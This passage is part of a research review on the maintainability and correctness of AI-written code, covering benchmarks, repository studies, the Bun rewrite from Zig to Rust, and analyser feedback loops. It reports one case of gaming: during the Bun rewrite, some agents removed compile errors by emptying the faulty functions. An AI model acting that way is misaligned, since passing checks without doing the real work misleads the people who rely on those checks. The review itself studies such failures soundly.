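| GPT-5.3 Codex | None | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Avoid wasteful code | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Avoid wasteful code | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Avoid wasteful code | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

The code was much tidier from the start, but in most cases it still got worse at about the same rate. The tidier programs passed no more steps than the others. GPT-5.5 passed fewer, though some of that drop may be luck, since the row without an instruction shows each model's best run. Asking the agent to write a plan first had similar effects, and on average the two instructions raised the cost of each step by 12%.

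Instructions about quality don't always produce tidier code, even at the start. Kadam found that, for every model in the trial, such instructions increased the number of maintainability problems an analyser reported when the model had only one call to write its code.

### The same bug on two versions of the code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used a shorter sequence of two edits, which let them compare agent and human code more directly. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into a pair:

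1. Take the functions that the task's reference patch changes, and delete their contents.
2. Have an agent write them again from a description. Keep its version only if the existing tests pass and the target tests still fail, so that the original bug is still there to fix.
3. Give the agent the benchmark's original task twice, once on its own version and once on the developers'.

They drew 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks. Four models had usable versions of 406 of them, and solved these numbers:

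| Model | On developers' code | On its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 (53%) | 191 (47%) |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46%) | 187 (46%) |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52%) | 173 (43%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53%) | 192 (47%) |

The average gap is about 5.5 points. The largest drop on a single benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. In a few combinations of model and benchmark, the agent did better on its own code, most clearly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a benchmark with only 16 shared tasks. Each model tried each task once per version, so small differences mean little.

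Patel and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the tasks that an agent solved only on the developers' code from those that it solved only on its own. Differences between the two versions in complexity and length didn't help to predict the outcome. Differences in how they checked their input or handled errors did. When the agent's version differed in this way, the odds that only the developers' version led to success were 1.83 times as high. An invented example shows the kind of difference they mean:

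```
timeout = config.timeout                    # stops with an error if it is missing
timeout = getattr(config, "timeout", None)  # continues without a value
```

If the existing tests always supply a timeout, they pass with either version. But a later fix may depend on the error, in which case it will work only with the first version.

These differences explain only part of the gap. A language model attributed about a fifth of the failures it examined to these differences, and all the measures together predicted the outcomes only weakly.

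### Untidy code or undetected errors

The gap between agent and human code is about one point in BOBA-Bench but 5.5 in CodeThread. CodeThread's models are older, which may explain some of the difference. They may also have memorised the developers' code from SWE-bench, which would make that code easier for them to work on.

The studies also disagree about failures that occur when an agent's code passes all the tests so far but differs from the developers' code in some detail that a later test relies on. CodeThread counts these failures as a downside of building on agent code. Cuadron and Gupta attributed them to the tests and removed the chains where they occurred. Which treatment is right depends on whether the detail mattered to anyone using the program, and neither study had people decide that case by case.

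On either reading, the trouble comes from behaviour that no test had checked. Evidence that untidiness makes later edits fail is much weaker. In CodeThread, complexity and length didn't predict which follow-on edits would fail. In SlopCodeBench, instructions that cut erosion by a third or more didn't raise the share of steps the agents passed. Over sequences of 2 to 20 edits, undetected errors appear to do more harm than untidy code. So it makes sense to run every available test before the next edit and to add tests for each finished feature.

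Untidiness could still matter over longer periods. Half the projects in BOBA-Bench had fewer than about 425 lines of code when their first chain began, and an agent can read a program of that size in full. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost per step more than doubled from the first step to the last. Longer programs and harder requests would also raise the cost, so it is unknown how much of the increase comes from untidiness.

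In all three studies, the next programmer was also an agent. A person may find duplicated code and a 240-line function much harder to work with than an agent does, but Patel and colleagues did not test this because they would have had to recruit many developers. None of the studies varied only the tidiness of the code while keeping its behaviour fixed. Researchers could use BOBA-Bench to do this by having one agent clean up the code after each request, without changing what it does, and comparing its results with those of an agent that doesn't.

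## AI-written commits in real repositories

In the experiments on sequences of edits, each sequence had at most twenty requests, and an agent wrote every change. Real projects run for years, with people and agents editing the same code. Their public histories record what happened to AI-written code after it was merged. Counting these results is much easier than interpreting them, because nobody assigned the work to people and AI at random.

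### What 302,600 commits introduced

Liu and colleagues collected about 302,600 AI-written commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories for *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (first released in March 2026 and later revised). They identified the commits by an account such as `copilot-swe-agent[bot]`, an author name or email address belonging to a tool, or a line in the commit message crediting a tool as co-author. The tools are GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin.

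They ran static analysers on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files that each commit changed, leaving out tests and documentation, and compared the findings before and after. The commits introduced 484,366 findings:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 89.3% | A handler that catches every exception |
| Correctness problems | 6.0% | A name that nothing defines |
| Security problems | 4.7% | A database query built from a user's text |

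Depending on the tool, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one finding. The study's first version, whose totals are nearly the same, reports 28,149 correctness problems in 1,646 commits, an average of about 17 per commit. More than four-fifths were undefined names. An analyser normally reports an undefined name every time the code uses it, so one forgotten definition can produce many findings. The share of commits affected is therefore a better measure of how often something went wrong than the number of findings.

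The first version reported that share as above 15% for every tool. This doesn't fit its totals of 26,564 affected commits out of 304,362 (8.7%), unless the percentages were calculated without some of the commits. The revised range is easier to reconcile with the totals.

The commits added 432,748 code smells but removed 439,817, so the code ended up with slightly fewer. They added more correctness and security problems than they removed. In the first version, they added nearly twice as many security problems as they removed.

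These balances are probably too favourable, because Liu and colleagues' procedure also counts a finding as fixed when the commit only deleted or moved the code around it. The commits fixed 7,069 more smells than they added, but that difference is less than 2% of the number added and could easily come from such cases. The true balances for correctness and security are probably worse than reported.

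Of the findings they checked by hand, Liu and colleagues judged 85.9% to be real problems and found that they had attributed 99% correctly. A real finding can still be harmless. The first version includes 24,444 unused arguments in Python functions, but when a library calls a function, the function often has to accept an argument it doesn't need. It also includes 1,718 findings for merely importing `subprocess`, the Python module for running other programs.

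In the revised version, 22.7% of the introduced findings were still present in the latest state of the repository. The first version put the figure at 24.2% and broke it down further:

| Findings in the first version | Still present |
|---|---|
| Security problems | 41.1% |
| Correctness problems | 30.3% |
| Code smells | 22.7% |
| Any type, introduced less than 3 months earlier | 24.8% |
| Any type, introduced more than 9 months earlier | 19.2% |

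The last two rows suggest that findings either disappear within weeks or tend to stay, though the older commits also came from older tools. The high figure for security may partly reflect harmless warnings, which would survive because nobody has a reason to remove them. The data don't show whether a developer overlooked a finding or saw it and decided it didn't matter.

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written commits with human-written ones. They considered such a comparison too unreliable, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace and commits with an AI label often include human edits. Readers therefore can't tell from the study's totals whether AI tools introduce more problems than people do.

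### Case reports

Individual cases are more informative about what the problems were and how they ended. One is the undefined variable in Firecrawl. According to its title, Devin's commit was meant to undo an accidental change to the way the code handled a parameter called `cache`. It left one method like this, in shortened form:

```
async def generate_llms_text(self, url, *, max_urls=None, ...):
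    response = await self.async_generate_llms_text(
        url,
        cache=cache,    # nothing called cache exists here
        ...)
```

The file still loaded, but every call to the method failed until the maintainer removed the argument 42 days later. During that time, the project can't have had a working gate that tested this method or used a linter to check for undefined names.

The second case comes from librealsense, Intel's software for its depth cameras. Copilot replaced bare numbers with named constants in a script that tests the cameras' frame rate. The commit was supposed to make the code more readable without changing what it did, but Copilot never defined one of the constants, so the script crashed when it reached `time.sleep(DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC)`. The maintainer added the missing line, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC = 3`, more than three weeks later. A script like this presumably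 needs a camera attached, which may be why nobody noticed sooner, but a linter would have found the mistake without one.

Liu and colleagues describe several other cases. Here are six in order of how long the problem lasted:

| Project | Tool | Problem | Time until fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchiveBox | Claude Code | Handler that hides every error | Hours |
| Stirling-PDF | Claude | Unused variable | One day |
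| librealsense | Copilot | Undefined constant | Over three weeks |
| data-formulator | Copilot | Database query that includes a table name supplied by the user | Several weeks |
| Firecrawl | Devin | Undefined variable | 42 days |
| crewAI-tools | Devin | Web request with no time limit | Not fixed, present since December 2024 |

In these six cases, a problem's severity had little to do with how long it lasted. A harmless unused variable in Stirling-PDF lasted a day, while a possible vulnerability in Microsoft's data-formulator lasted for weeks. In the two quickest cases, the commit messages suggest that a tool had flagged the problem. Stirling-PDF's fix is titled "Fix TypeScript linting error", and ArchiveBox's responds to review comments from an account called `cubic-dev-ai`. Six hand-picked cases prove nothing about the other 484,360 findings, but they fit Facebook's experience that developers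 fix problems a tool shows them during review.

### Comparisons with human-written code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, built a human comparison group. They searched public code for comments in which developers credit an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and identified the function or file each comment refers to. They checked samples by hand and found that the comments described 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files as AI-generated.

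Mao and colleagues tried to match each piece of AI-written code with up to two pieces of human-written code from the same repository and in the same language, with a similar length and a nearby location where possible. The human-written code also had to predate the repository's first known AI-assisted commit, which makes hidden AI use less likely. They found matches for 36,855 functions and similar units and for 7,471 whole files.

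The two groups were very similar. Most measures of length, structure and complexity differed slightly or not at all. CodeQL, a static analyser that looks for bugs and security holes, reported fewer problems in the AI-written code:

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL findings per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-risk findings per 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |
| Duplicated lines | 14.3% | 27.6% |

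Unused code is the most common kind of finding in both groups, making up 51.0% of findings in human-written code and 44.6% in AI-written code. Based on those shares, it accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in the first row. The rates of high-risk findings are almost equal, so the AI-written code looks tidier but not safer. The result varies by language. In C, for example, the AI-written code had more findings than the human-written code.

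The duplication figures show the opposite pattern from SlopCodeBench, where agents' programs contained far more duplicated code than open-source projects. Most of the code in Mao and colleagues' sample comes from general-purpose chatbots, and a developer chose it, probably edited it and put it into an existing project. The agents in SlopCodeBench built whole programs alone, so their results may better reflect what happens when nobody looks after the code.

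After the first week, however, the AI-written code was changed more than the human-written code, and by more people, over both 30 and 90 days. It also received slightly more fixes. Mao and colleagues interpret this as work moving from writing code to maintaining it. The difference may also come from how they chose the human-written code. To avoid immature code, they took it only from periods when the repository's size was roughly stable, and code from such periods is likely to change less afterwards, whoever wrote it.

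Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared people and agents over the same seven months, December 2024 to July 2025. The study covers 33,596 pull requests by agents and 4,027 by people, and follows the merged ones for 90 days:

| Author | Pull requests merged | Merged ones later reverted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
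| People | 76% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ from people by more than chance would explain, and even those differences are hard to attribute to code quality. Kraishan counted a revert when a later commit to the pull request's most-edited file had a message about reverting, so the count can include reverts of other changes to that file. All the human pull requests come from repositories that agents also worked on, but most of the agents' pull requests come from other repositories, and Codex may have had easier work.

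Kraishan also found that 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained a pattern associated with security problems, compared with 4.6% of people's. The agents were less likely to write passwords into the code, for example. Their changes needed no more follow-up work per changed line than people's did. This finding conflicts with Mao and colleagues' result and strengthens the suspicion that the quiet periods influenced it.

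A third result falls between the two. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab (2026) in which developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but when they did, it was more often to correct it than to adapt it to a new purpose. A count of later changes alone would not distinguish corrections from adaptations.

None of these comparisons shows that merged AI-written code is clearly worse per line than the human-written code around it. But they cover only code that somebody chose to keep, and an AI tool can also change how much code a project accumulates.

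### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied whole projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, rather than individual commits. Cursor users can store instructions for the agent in a file such as `.cursorrules`, and the first commit containing one shows roughly when a project started using Cursor. The study found 806 projects with such a file, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

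Comparing each project with its own past would be misleading, because most projects grow anyway. He and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in similar projects that didn't adopt the tool:

```
effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)
```

Take an invented pair of projects, each with 200 analyser warnings at the start:

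| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts Cursor | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Doesn't adopt it | 200 | 230 | +15% |

Judging by the second project, the first would have reached 230 warnings without Cursor. It has 300, which is 30% more, so the estimated effect is 30% rather than 50%.

The comparison works only if the adopting project and its comparison project would have developed in the same way without Cursor. To make that plausible, He and colleagues chose 1,380 comparison projects that used the same languages and had similar activity in the months before adoption. They used a statistical model to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, allowing for permanent differences between projects and for trends that affected all of them. They also found no significant difference in how the two groups had been developing before adoption.

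These are the average effects after adoption. The last three measures come from SonarQube, whose complexity score is meant to reflect how hard the code is to understand.

| Measure | Estimated effect | Clearly more than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Analyser warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Total complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

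In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high.

A second analysis examined how code size, development speed and the quality measures affected one another. It attributed the additional warnings mainly to the growth of the code and found no separate effect of Cursor on them, which fits the small differences that Mao and colleagues found. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. A team still has to deal with the larger number of warnings, but a gate that compares warnings per line would have detected very little.

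He and colleagues also argue that the accumulated problems slow a project down later, but their estimates suggest this explains only a small part of why the speed gain vanished. Complexity would have to roughly triple, or warnings increase about fivefold, to cancel the gain, and the increases they measured were far smaller. They consider it highly plausible that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped. Projects remained faster in months when their developers were still editing Cursor's instructions.

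The results describe the tools of 2024 and early 2025 in open-source projects, where a tool is easy to abandon. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reviews this kind of research and finds consistent short-term gains in speed, but effects on quality that depend on the measure, the period and the setting.

### AI edits to build files

A build file tells a tool such as Maven or Gradle how to assemble a program and which outside libraries to fetch. A bad edit to one can pass today's build and cause trouble later. Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026), in *AI builds, We Analyze*, ran Sniffer, a static analyser for build files, on 945 files before and after agents had changed them in 387 pull requests:

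| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| No smells before or after | 824 |
| New smells | 66 |
| Old smells removed | 31 |
| Old smells unchanged | 24 |

Most of the edits were probably too small to affect code quality much. In a sample of 100 files without smells, the agents mainly made simple changes such as updating a version number. But the 66 files that got worse gained 364 smells in total, while the 31 that improved lost only 54.

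The most common new smell, with 97 cases, was a wildcard version, which makes the build tool fetch any library version within a range, often the newest, instead of a fixed one. The project builds and passes its tests on the day of the edit, but may stop building months later when the library's developers release an incompatible version. By then, the base revision of whatever edit someone is checking will fail too. Five new smells were passwords or other credentials written directly into a build file, which a build doesn't detect either.

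Developers merged 61.4% of the pull requests, usually without changes and right after the automatic checks had passed. Changes to build files therefore often only had to pass these checks to be accepted, so a project that wants to keep out wildcard versions or stored passwords needs to add a check for them.

The rate of new smells varied widely between agents. Copilot introduced 226 in 266 files and Codex introduced 53 in 326, although their tasks may have differed. Without a human comparison group, it is unclear whether developers would have written fewer wildcards.

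### Hidden AI use and the choice of work

Any comparison between AI and human code becomes less informative if some of the "human" code secretly came from an AI tool. Suppose that the hidden AI code is like the rest of the AI code. Then:

```
measured difference = true difference × (1 − hidden AI share of the "human" code)
```

Kraishan's human pull requests date from 2025, so some of them probably contain AI-written code. If AI tools wrote 40% of the supposedly human code, a true difference of ten points between AI and human code would look like six. Mao and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using older human code, but then the AI and human code come from different periods in a project's life. As more developers use AI, recent code that is certainly human will become harder to find.

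In the Cursor study, developers on many of the comparison projects may also have been using Copilot or a chatbot without leaving a trace, so He and colleagues estimate the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice, which may already include other AI tools. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applies the same method to agents that open their own pull requests. It finds large early gains in speed only in projects where the agent was the first AI tool to leave a trace. Where developers already used an AI editor, the gains were small or short-lived.

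A harder problem is that developers choose which work to give to an AI tool. Mao and colleagues found that 62% of AI-assisted commits fell within 30 days before a release, compared with 69% of human commits, and suggest that developers avoid AI when stability matters most. The AI-assisted commits were also smaller, but in Kraishan's data the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for the median human one. AI-written code will look good in the records if developers keep the delicate work for themselves, but it may look bad if they give AI the large, tedious changes.

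Matching by repository, language and size removes only differences researchers can measure. Difference-in-differences removes permanent differences between projects, but not the effects of other decisions made at the time of adoption. A team might install Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature, which would have added code and warnings anyway. To separate the tool's effect from the task's, researchers would have to randomly assign similar tasks to people with and without AI, then follow the merged code for months.

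### A million lines accepted on tests

The commit databases rarely show why someone accepted a change, but first-hand accounts can. One of the most detailed is about Bun, a program for running and testing JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Claude at once. The finished change added about a million lines. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so the account is not neutral.

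As with the Java migrations, the new program was supposed to behave exactly like the old one. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions.

Once the agents had translated every file, the first step was to get the code to build. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner divided among the agents. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and reports that the behaviour stopped within hours.

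Sumner merged the change only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and after confirming by hand that the tests were really running. On the Linux machine, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million individual checks. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. At least one test had failed along the way because the new code was better. The test expected an error on extremely deeply nested input, which the Rust version could read.

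Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work, looking only for faults. They caught errors in code that had compiled, including one that would have made the program free the same memory twice. Sumner doesn't report how many faults they missed. They could check the new code against the Zig original, which probably made their task easier than that of the reviewers in BOBA-Bench, who did little better than guessing. Sumner also read a lot of the code, but nobody could have read all of it in 11 days.

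The check for new analyser findings had no direct equivalent, because findings in Zig code can't be matched with findings in Rust. The Rust compiler partly replaced it by rejecting many kinds of memory error that Zig allows. It doesn't do this inside blocks marked `unsafe`, which held about 4% of the new code when Sumner wrote the account.

By July 2026, eight weeks after the merge, Bun's developers knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In simplified form:

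```
assert(add_file(f) == expected)          // Zig: always adds the file
debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)   // Rust: release builds skip the whole line
```

Developers' builds still added the file, but the version for users didn't, which broke automatic page updates in some React projects. Another regression came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code, marked in a comment for replacement in a later phase. The value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed on some real projects that exceeded the new limit.

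Nineteen is a small number for a change of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig release. However, the nineteen include only what users had found by then, while the Rust version was still a preview. It already had many users, because Anthropic had been shipping it inside Claude Code since 17 June. Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun's version number in a local copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic was shipping it.

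Sumner considered passing the tests enough to merge the Rust code, but wasn't yet confident enough to release it. In the weeks after the merge, the team put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and ran its parsers (the parts that read input files) around the clock on automatically generated input. The parser testing led to about 15 more fixes.

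## Trials of checks as feedback and as selection rules

Most of the studies so far use checks only to judge finished edits. A project can also use checks earlier, either by showing the agent the results and letting it revise the edit, or by having a model write several versions and keeping the one with the best results. Either method should produce edits that do better on the checks but may not be better in other ways. For example, during Bun's move to Rust, some agents got rid of compile errors by emptying the functions that caused them.

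### Telling an agent which tests to run

To catch regressions that the tests near the changed files miss, Alonso and colleagues built a tool, TDAD, that picks out the tests an edit is most likely to break. It reads a Python project without running it and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests probably cover which code. It judges the last partly by name, linking `test_payments.py` to `payments.py`, for example. It then scores how closely each test is connected to the changed code:

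```
score = 0.7 × weight for the kind of link + 0.3 × confidence in the link
```

A test that calls the changed code directly scores 0.97, one that reaches it through other functions scores 0.66, and one that only imports the changed file scores 0.49. The agent receives the result as a text file listing the related tests for each source file, with instructions to run them and fix any failures before submitting.

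Alonso and colleagues tried this on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder, a model small enough for a home computer. They compared it with the same model working unaided, and with instructions to write tests before code but no list of tests to check:

| | Unaided | Test-first instructions | Test-first instructions and TDAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
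| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke an existing test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

TDAD cut the per-test regression rate by 70%, but a regression gate would have blocked almost as many patches as before. Because the agent also produced fewer patches, the share of patches blocked would have risen slightly, from 30% to about a third.

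The agent broke 407 fewer tests with TDAD, and two tasks in astropy, an astronomy library, account for 390 of them. The unaided agent's patches for those tasks failed every existing test, 322 in one case and 80 in the other, perhaps because the code no longer loaded. With TDAD, the agent broke 12 tests on the first task and submitted nothing for the second. On the other 98 tasks, the totals were 160 without TDAD and 143 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

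The bad result for test-first instructions is just as fragile. Four patches that failed every existing test accounted for 683 of the 799 failures, and on two of those four tasks the unaided agent had submitted no patch. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions used up the small model's limited context window and led it to change more files. That may be right, but one run per task is weak evidence for it. They acknowledge that larger models may respond differently.

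None of the patches in the trial both solved its task and broke an existing test. So for this model, preventing regressions mostly meant that patches that failed to solve their tasks broke fewer existing tests. In a second trial, with another small model and 25 tasks, TDAD raised the number of patches from 10 to 17 and the number of solved tasks from 6 to 8. No patch broke an existing test, with or without TDAD.

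Before the second trial, Alonso and colleagues had an agent improve TDAD itself. The agent made one change at a time, and a program undid any change that lowered the share of tasks solved in a set of ten. That share reached 60%, but it was 32% on the 25 separate tasks of the second trial. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, but a gap like this is likely whenever the same few tasks are used both to select changes and to measure their success.

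Giving an agent a list of tests to run is still sensible. It takes few resources, and in BOBA-Bench, naming the failed tests helped Claude Opus 5.5 repair more of its errors. But TDAD's results are too uneven to show how many regressions it would prevent with a current agent.

### Returning an analyser's findings to the model

A static analyser can give feedback even when a project has few tests. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, tested this with GPT-4o on 470 short Python tasks, using Pylint and Bandit, an analyser that looks for security problems. Their loop works like this:

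1. GPT-4o writes a program.
2. The loop runs both analysers and inserts their findings into the program, next to the lines they concern.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the program to fix them.
4. The loop keeps the new version if its score is at least as high as the old one's, then returns to step 2, for up to ten rounds.

The score combines the findings with the task's tests:

```
score = −(total weight of the findings)    if the program passes its tests
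score = −∞                                 if it fails
```

A Bandit finding weighs between 10 and 30 and a Pylint finding weighs 3, so removing one serious security problem is worth as much as removing ten minor ones. These are the results when GPT-4o received all the findings at once:

| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a security finding | 45% | 14% |
| With a finding about naming, layout or documentation | 84% | 12% |
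| With a warning about risky code | 55% | 11% |
| With a finding about structure | 15% | 3% |
| With a finding that suggests an outright error | 20% | 14% |
| Passing their tests | 38% | 48% |

When GPT-4o received only one finding per round, a third of the programs still had a naming, layout or documentation problem after ten rounds.

The analysers may have contributed little to the ten-point rise in correctness. When a program failed its tests, the loop also gave GPT-4o the error details. GPT-4o had up to ten further attempts too, which would probably have raised the pass rate even without the analysers' findings.

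The formula also makes the tests look more protective than they are. If the old and new versions both fail, the loop keeps the one with the lower weight of findings. Since 62% of the programs failed at the start, the loop at first chose between versions of most programs by findings alone.

One of Blyth and colleagues' own examples shows why that matters. A function counts the rows in a database table, and Bandit warns that it builds its query by inserting the table's name as text, which could let an attacker change the query. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder:

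```
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"               # before
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))    # after
```

Placeholders are the usual remedy for this problem, and Blyth and colleagues count the finding as resolved. But the database is SQLite, which accepts placeholders for values but not for table names, so the new query always fails. The function catches the error, and the caller never gets a count. A test on a real table would expose this, but the loop could still keep the new version if the old one had failed its tests too.

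The rewriting also made some code worse. About 5% of the proposed versions had more security findings than the version before, and GPT-4o introduced a syntax error 189 times across all the experiments. The loop could discard many of these versions. However, the trial used Bandit and Pylint to select the problems, to help decide which version to keep and to count the findings before and after. It therefore shows that GPT-4o can remove most findings when given them, but finding out whether the code improved requires a different measure.

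### Techniques compared at equal numbers of calls

In Kadam's review, only 70 of the 628 studies measured any kind of quality other than the one their technique was meant to improve. Many studies also compared a single answer from the model with a technique that calls the model several times, which gives the technique more chances to succeed.

Kadam therefore ran a trial that gave every technique the same number of model calls and used best-of-n sampling as the baseline. With four calls, the model writes four separate answers. A program discards those that fail the examples in the task description and keeps the one with the lowest weighted total of findings. The model never sees the analysers' findings, which are used only to select an answer.

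The trial used Claude Opus 5.5 and three open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B, whose results are in the table. All rows except the first use four calls. The judge is a language model that rates readability and maintainability from 1 to 5. The last column comes from a benchmark that attacks the finished programs.

| Technique | Maintainability findings per 1,000 lines | Judge's rating | Programs with a security finding | Programs that work and withstand the attacks |
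|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 26.5 | 3.74 | 45% | 33% |
| Instruction to write good code | 24.7 | 4.03 | 44% | 36% |
| Model criticises its own code | 24.6 | 4.21 | 41% | 35% |
| Separate reviewer | 23.1 | 4.16 | 39% | 35% |
| Analyser feedback | 10.2 | 3.94 | 15% | 38% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 36% | 40% |

The analyser feedback follows Blyth and colleagues' design. By the analysers' own counts, it left about half as many maintainability findings as sampling did. But the judge scored the sampled code higher for all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points, and a second judge from another company also scored it higher for three of them.

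The first judge still rated the code written with feedback higher than a single answer on three of the four models. Two people also rated several hundred of the programs, and their ratings showed no clear difference between sampling and any other technique. The large drop in findings therefore seems to have brought no visible gain in readability over picking the best of four answers.

The security columns are more informative because they measure security in two ways. Compared with sampling, analyser feedback more than halved the share of programs with a security finding, but the share that worked and withstood attack did not clearly differ between the two methods on any of the four models.

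With only one call, instructions about quality increased maintainability findings by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines, depending on the model. However, every task description in the maintainability benchmarks already names the desired quality, so the trial measured the effect of asking a second time. In SlopCodeBench, where the tasks made no such request, similar instructions produced tidier programs.

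#### Effects on correctness

The results for correctness depend on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, a set of short exercises, analyser feedback lowered the pass rate of three models by 5 to 10 points compared with a single answer, even though the loop rejected any revision that failed the visible examples. There was no such loss on problems from programming contests held after the models were trained. HumanEval+ is older, so the models have probably seen the answers, and a model that already scores 96% can improve very little, so any large change would be a drop.

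DeepSWE uses real repositories, so it is closer to the work of editing a codebase. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75% of DeepSWE tasks in a single run, but 66% with up to four runs and analyser feedback. The three open-weight models showed no clear change, but they solved fewer than 20% of the tasks even without feedback. Analyser feedback may therefore lower solve rates on realistic work, though the evidence comes mainly from one model.

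#### Sixty-six published techniques

Kadam also tested 66 techniques from the literature on Gemma 4 31B, including other feedback loops, teams of agents and special training. Kadam judged each one on the main measure of the quality it was meant to improve. Only CodeChain clearly beat sampling, while 22 techniques were clearly worse and 43 were too close to call. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two clear wins, so CodeChain's result is weak evidence. Most techniques did beat a single answer, which helps explain why their inventors reported gains.

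Tests of 29 security techniques showed the same split. A program that searches for insecure patterns flagged fewer problems in code from 23 of the techniques than in code from sampling, but only 6 techniques produced a larger share of code that was both working and secure.

The comparison favours sampling for the 15 techniques aimed at readability or maintainability, because their main measure was Pylint's score and the sampling method uses Pylint, among other tools, to choose its answer. The comparison judged the other 51 techniques by measures that the sampling method doesn't use.

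Kadam is the study's only author, and the other people who rated the code were colleagues at the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the models compared, and it was also used as a judge and to screen the studies for the review. The maintainability figures include programs that don't work, which can look tidy because they leave things out. Most of the tasks involve writing a short program from scratch, so the results are weaker evidence about edits to existing code.

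### Quality feedback on patches to existing code

For *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025), Sun, Ståhl and colleagues asked people in industry what they wanted from AI-written code, then tried to obtain it on real repositories. Fifteen people from seven organisations attended the workshops, including three who co-wrote the study. Their main concern was maintainability, especially in large codebases with parts 10 to 15 years old, but they said they had no dependable way to measure it. The 109 papers that Sun and colleagues reviewed covered security about twice as often as maintainability.

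Sun and colleagues took 17 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Claude Sonnet 4 had all solved. They showed each model its own working patch with CodeQL's maintainability findings and asked it to rewrite the patch with fewer such findings.

Only 9 of GPT-4o's 17 new patches still solved the task. Five of the nine had fewer findings than before and four had the same number. Claude Sonnet 4 still solved 16 tasks, but 13 of its patches had as many findings as before, one had fewer and two had more. One of those two went from 3 to 44. When the feedback concerned security instead, GPT-4o solved only 2 of the 17 tasks. Some of these failures were formatting problems, since the models had to write the new patch in one go and many of the results could not be applied to the code.

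The counts are suspect. One task, from the data library xarray, accounted for over 90% of each model's original findings. On that task, Claude Sonnet 4's count fell from 386 to 181 under every instruction, including requests for faster code or lower memory use, so most of the 386 findings probably had little to do with the patch. The human-written patches add fewer than three lines on average, yet CodeQL attributed 30 unused global variables to them. If the comparison with the base revision was faulty, the models were trying to fix problems they hadn't caused, and rewriting their patches couldn't have helped.

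Even accurate counts of quality problems may differ too little to help choose between small fixes. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, compared an older and a newer model from each of two companies, again on SWE-bench Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. On the 71 tasks that both solved, their patches usually changed the number of CodeQL findings by the same amount, and the study found no clear difference in quality. Results were similar for the DeepSeek models.

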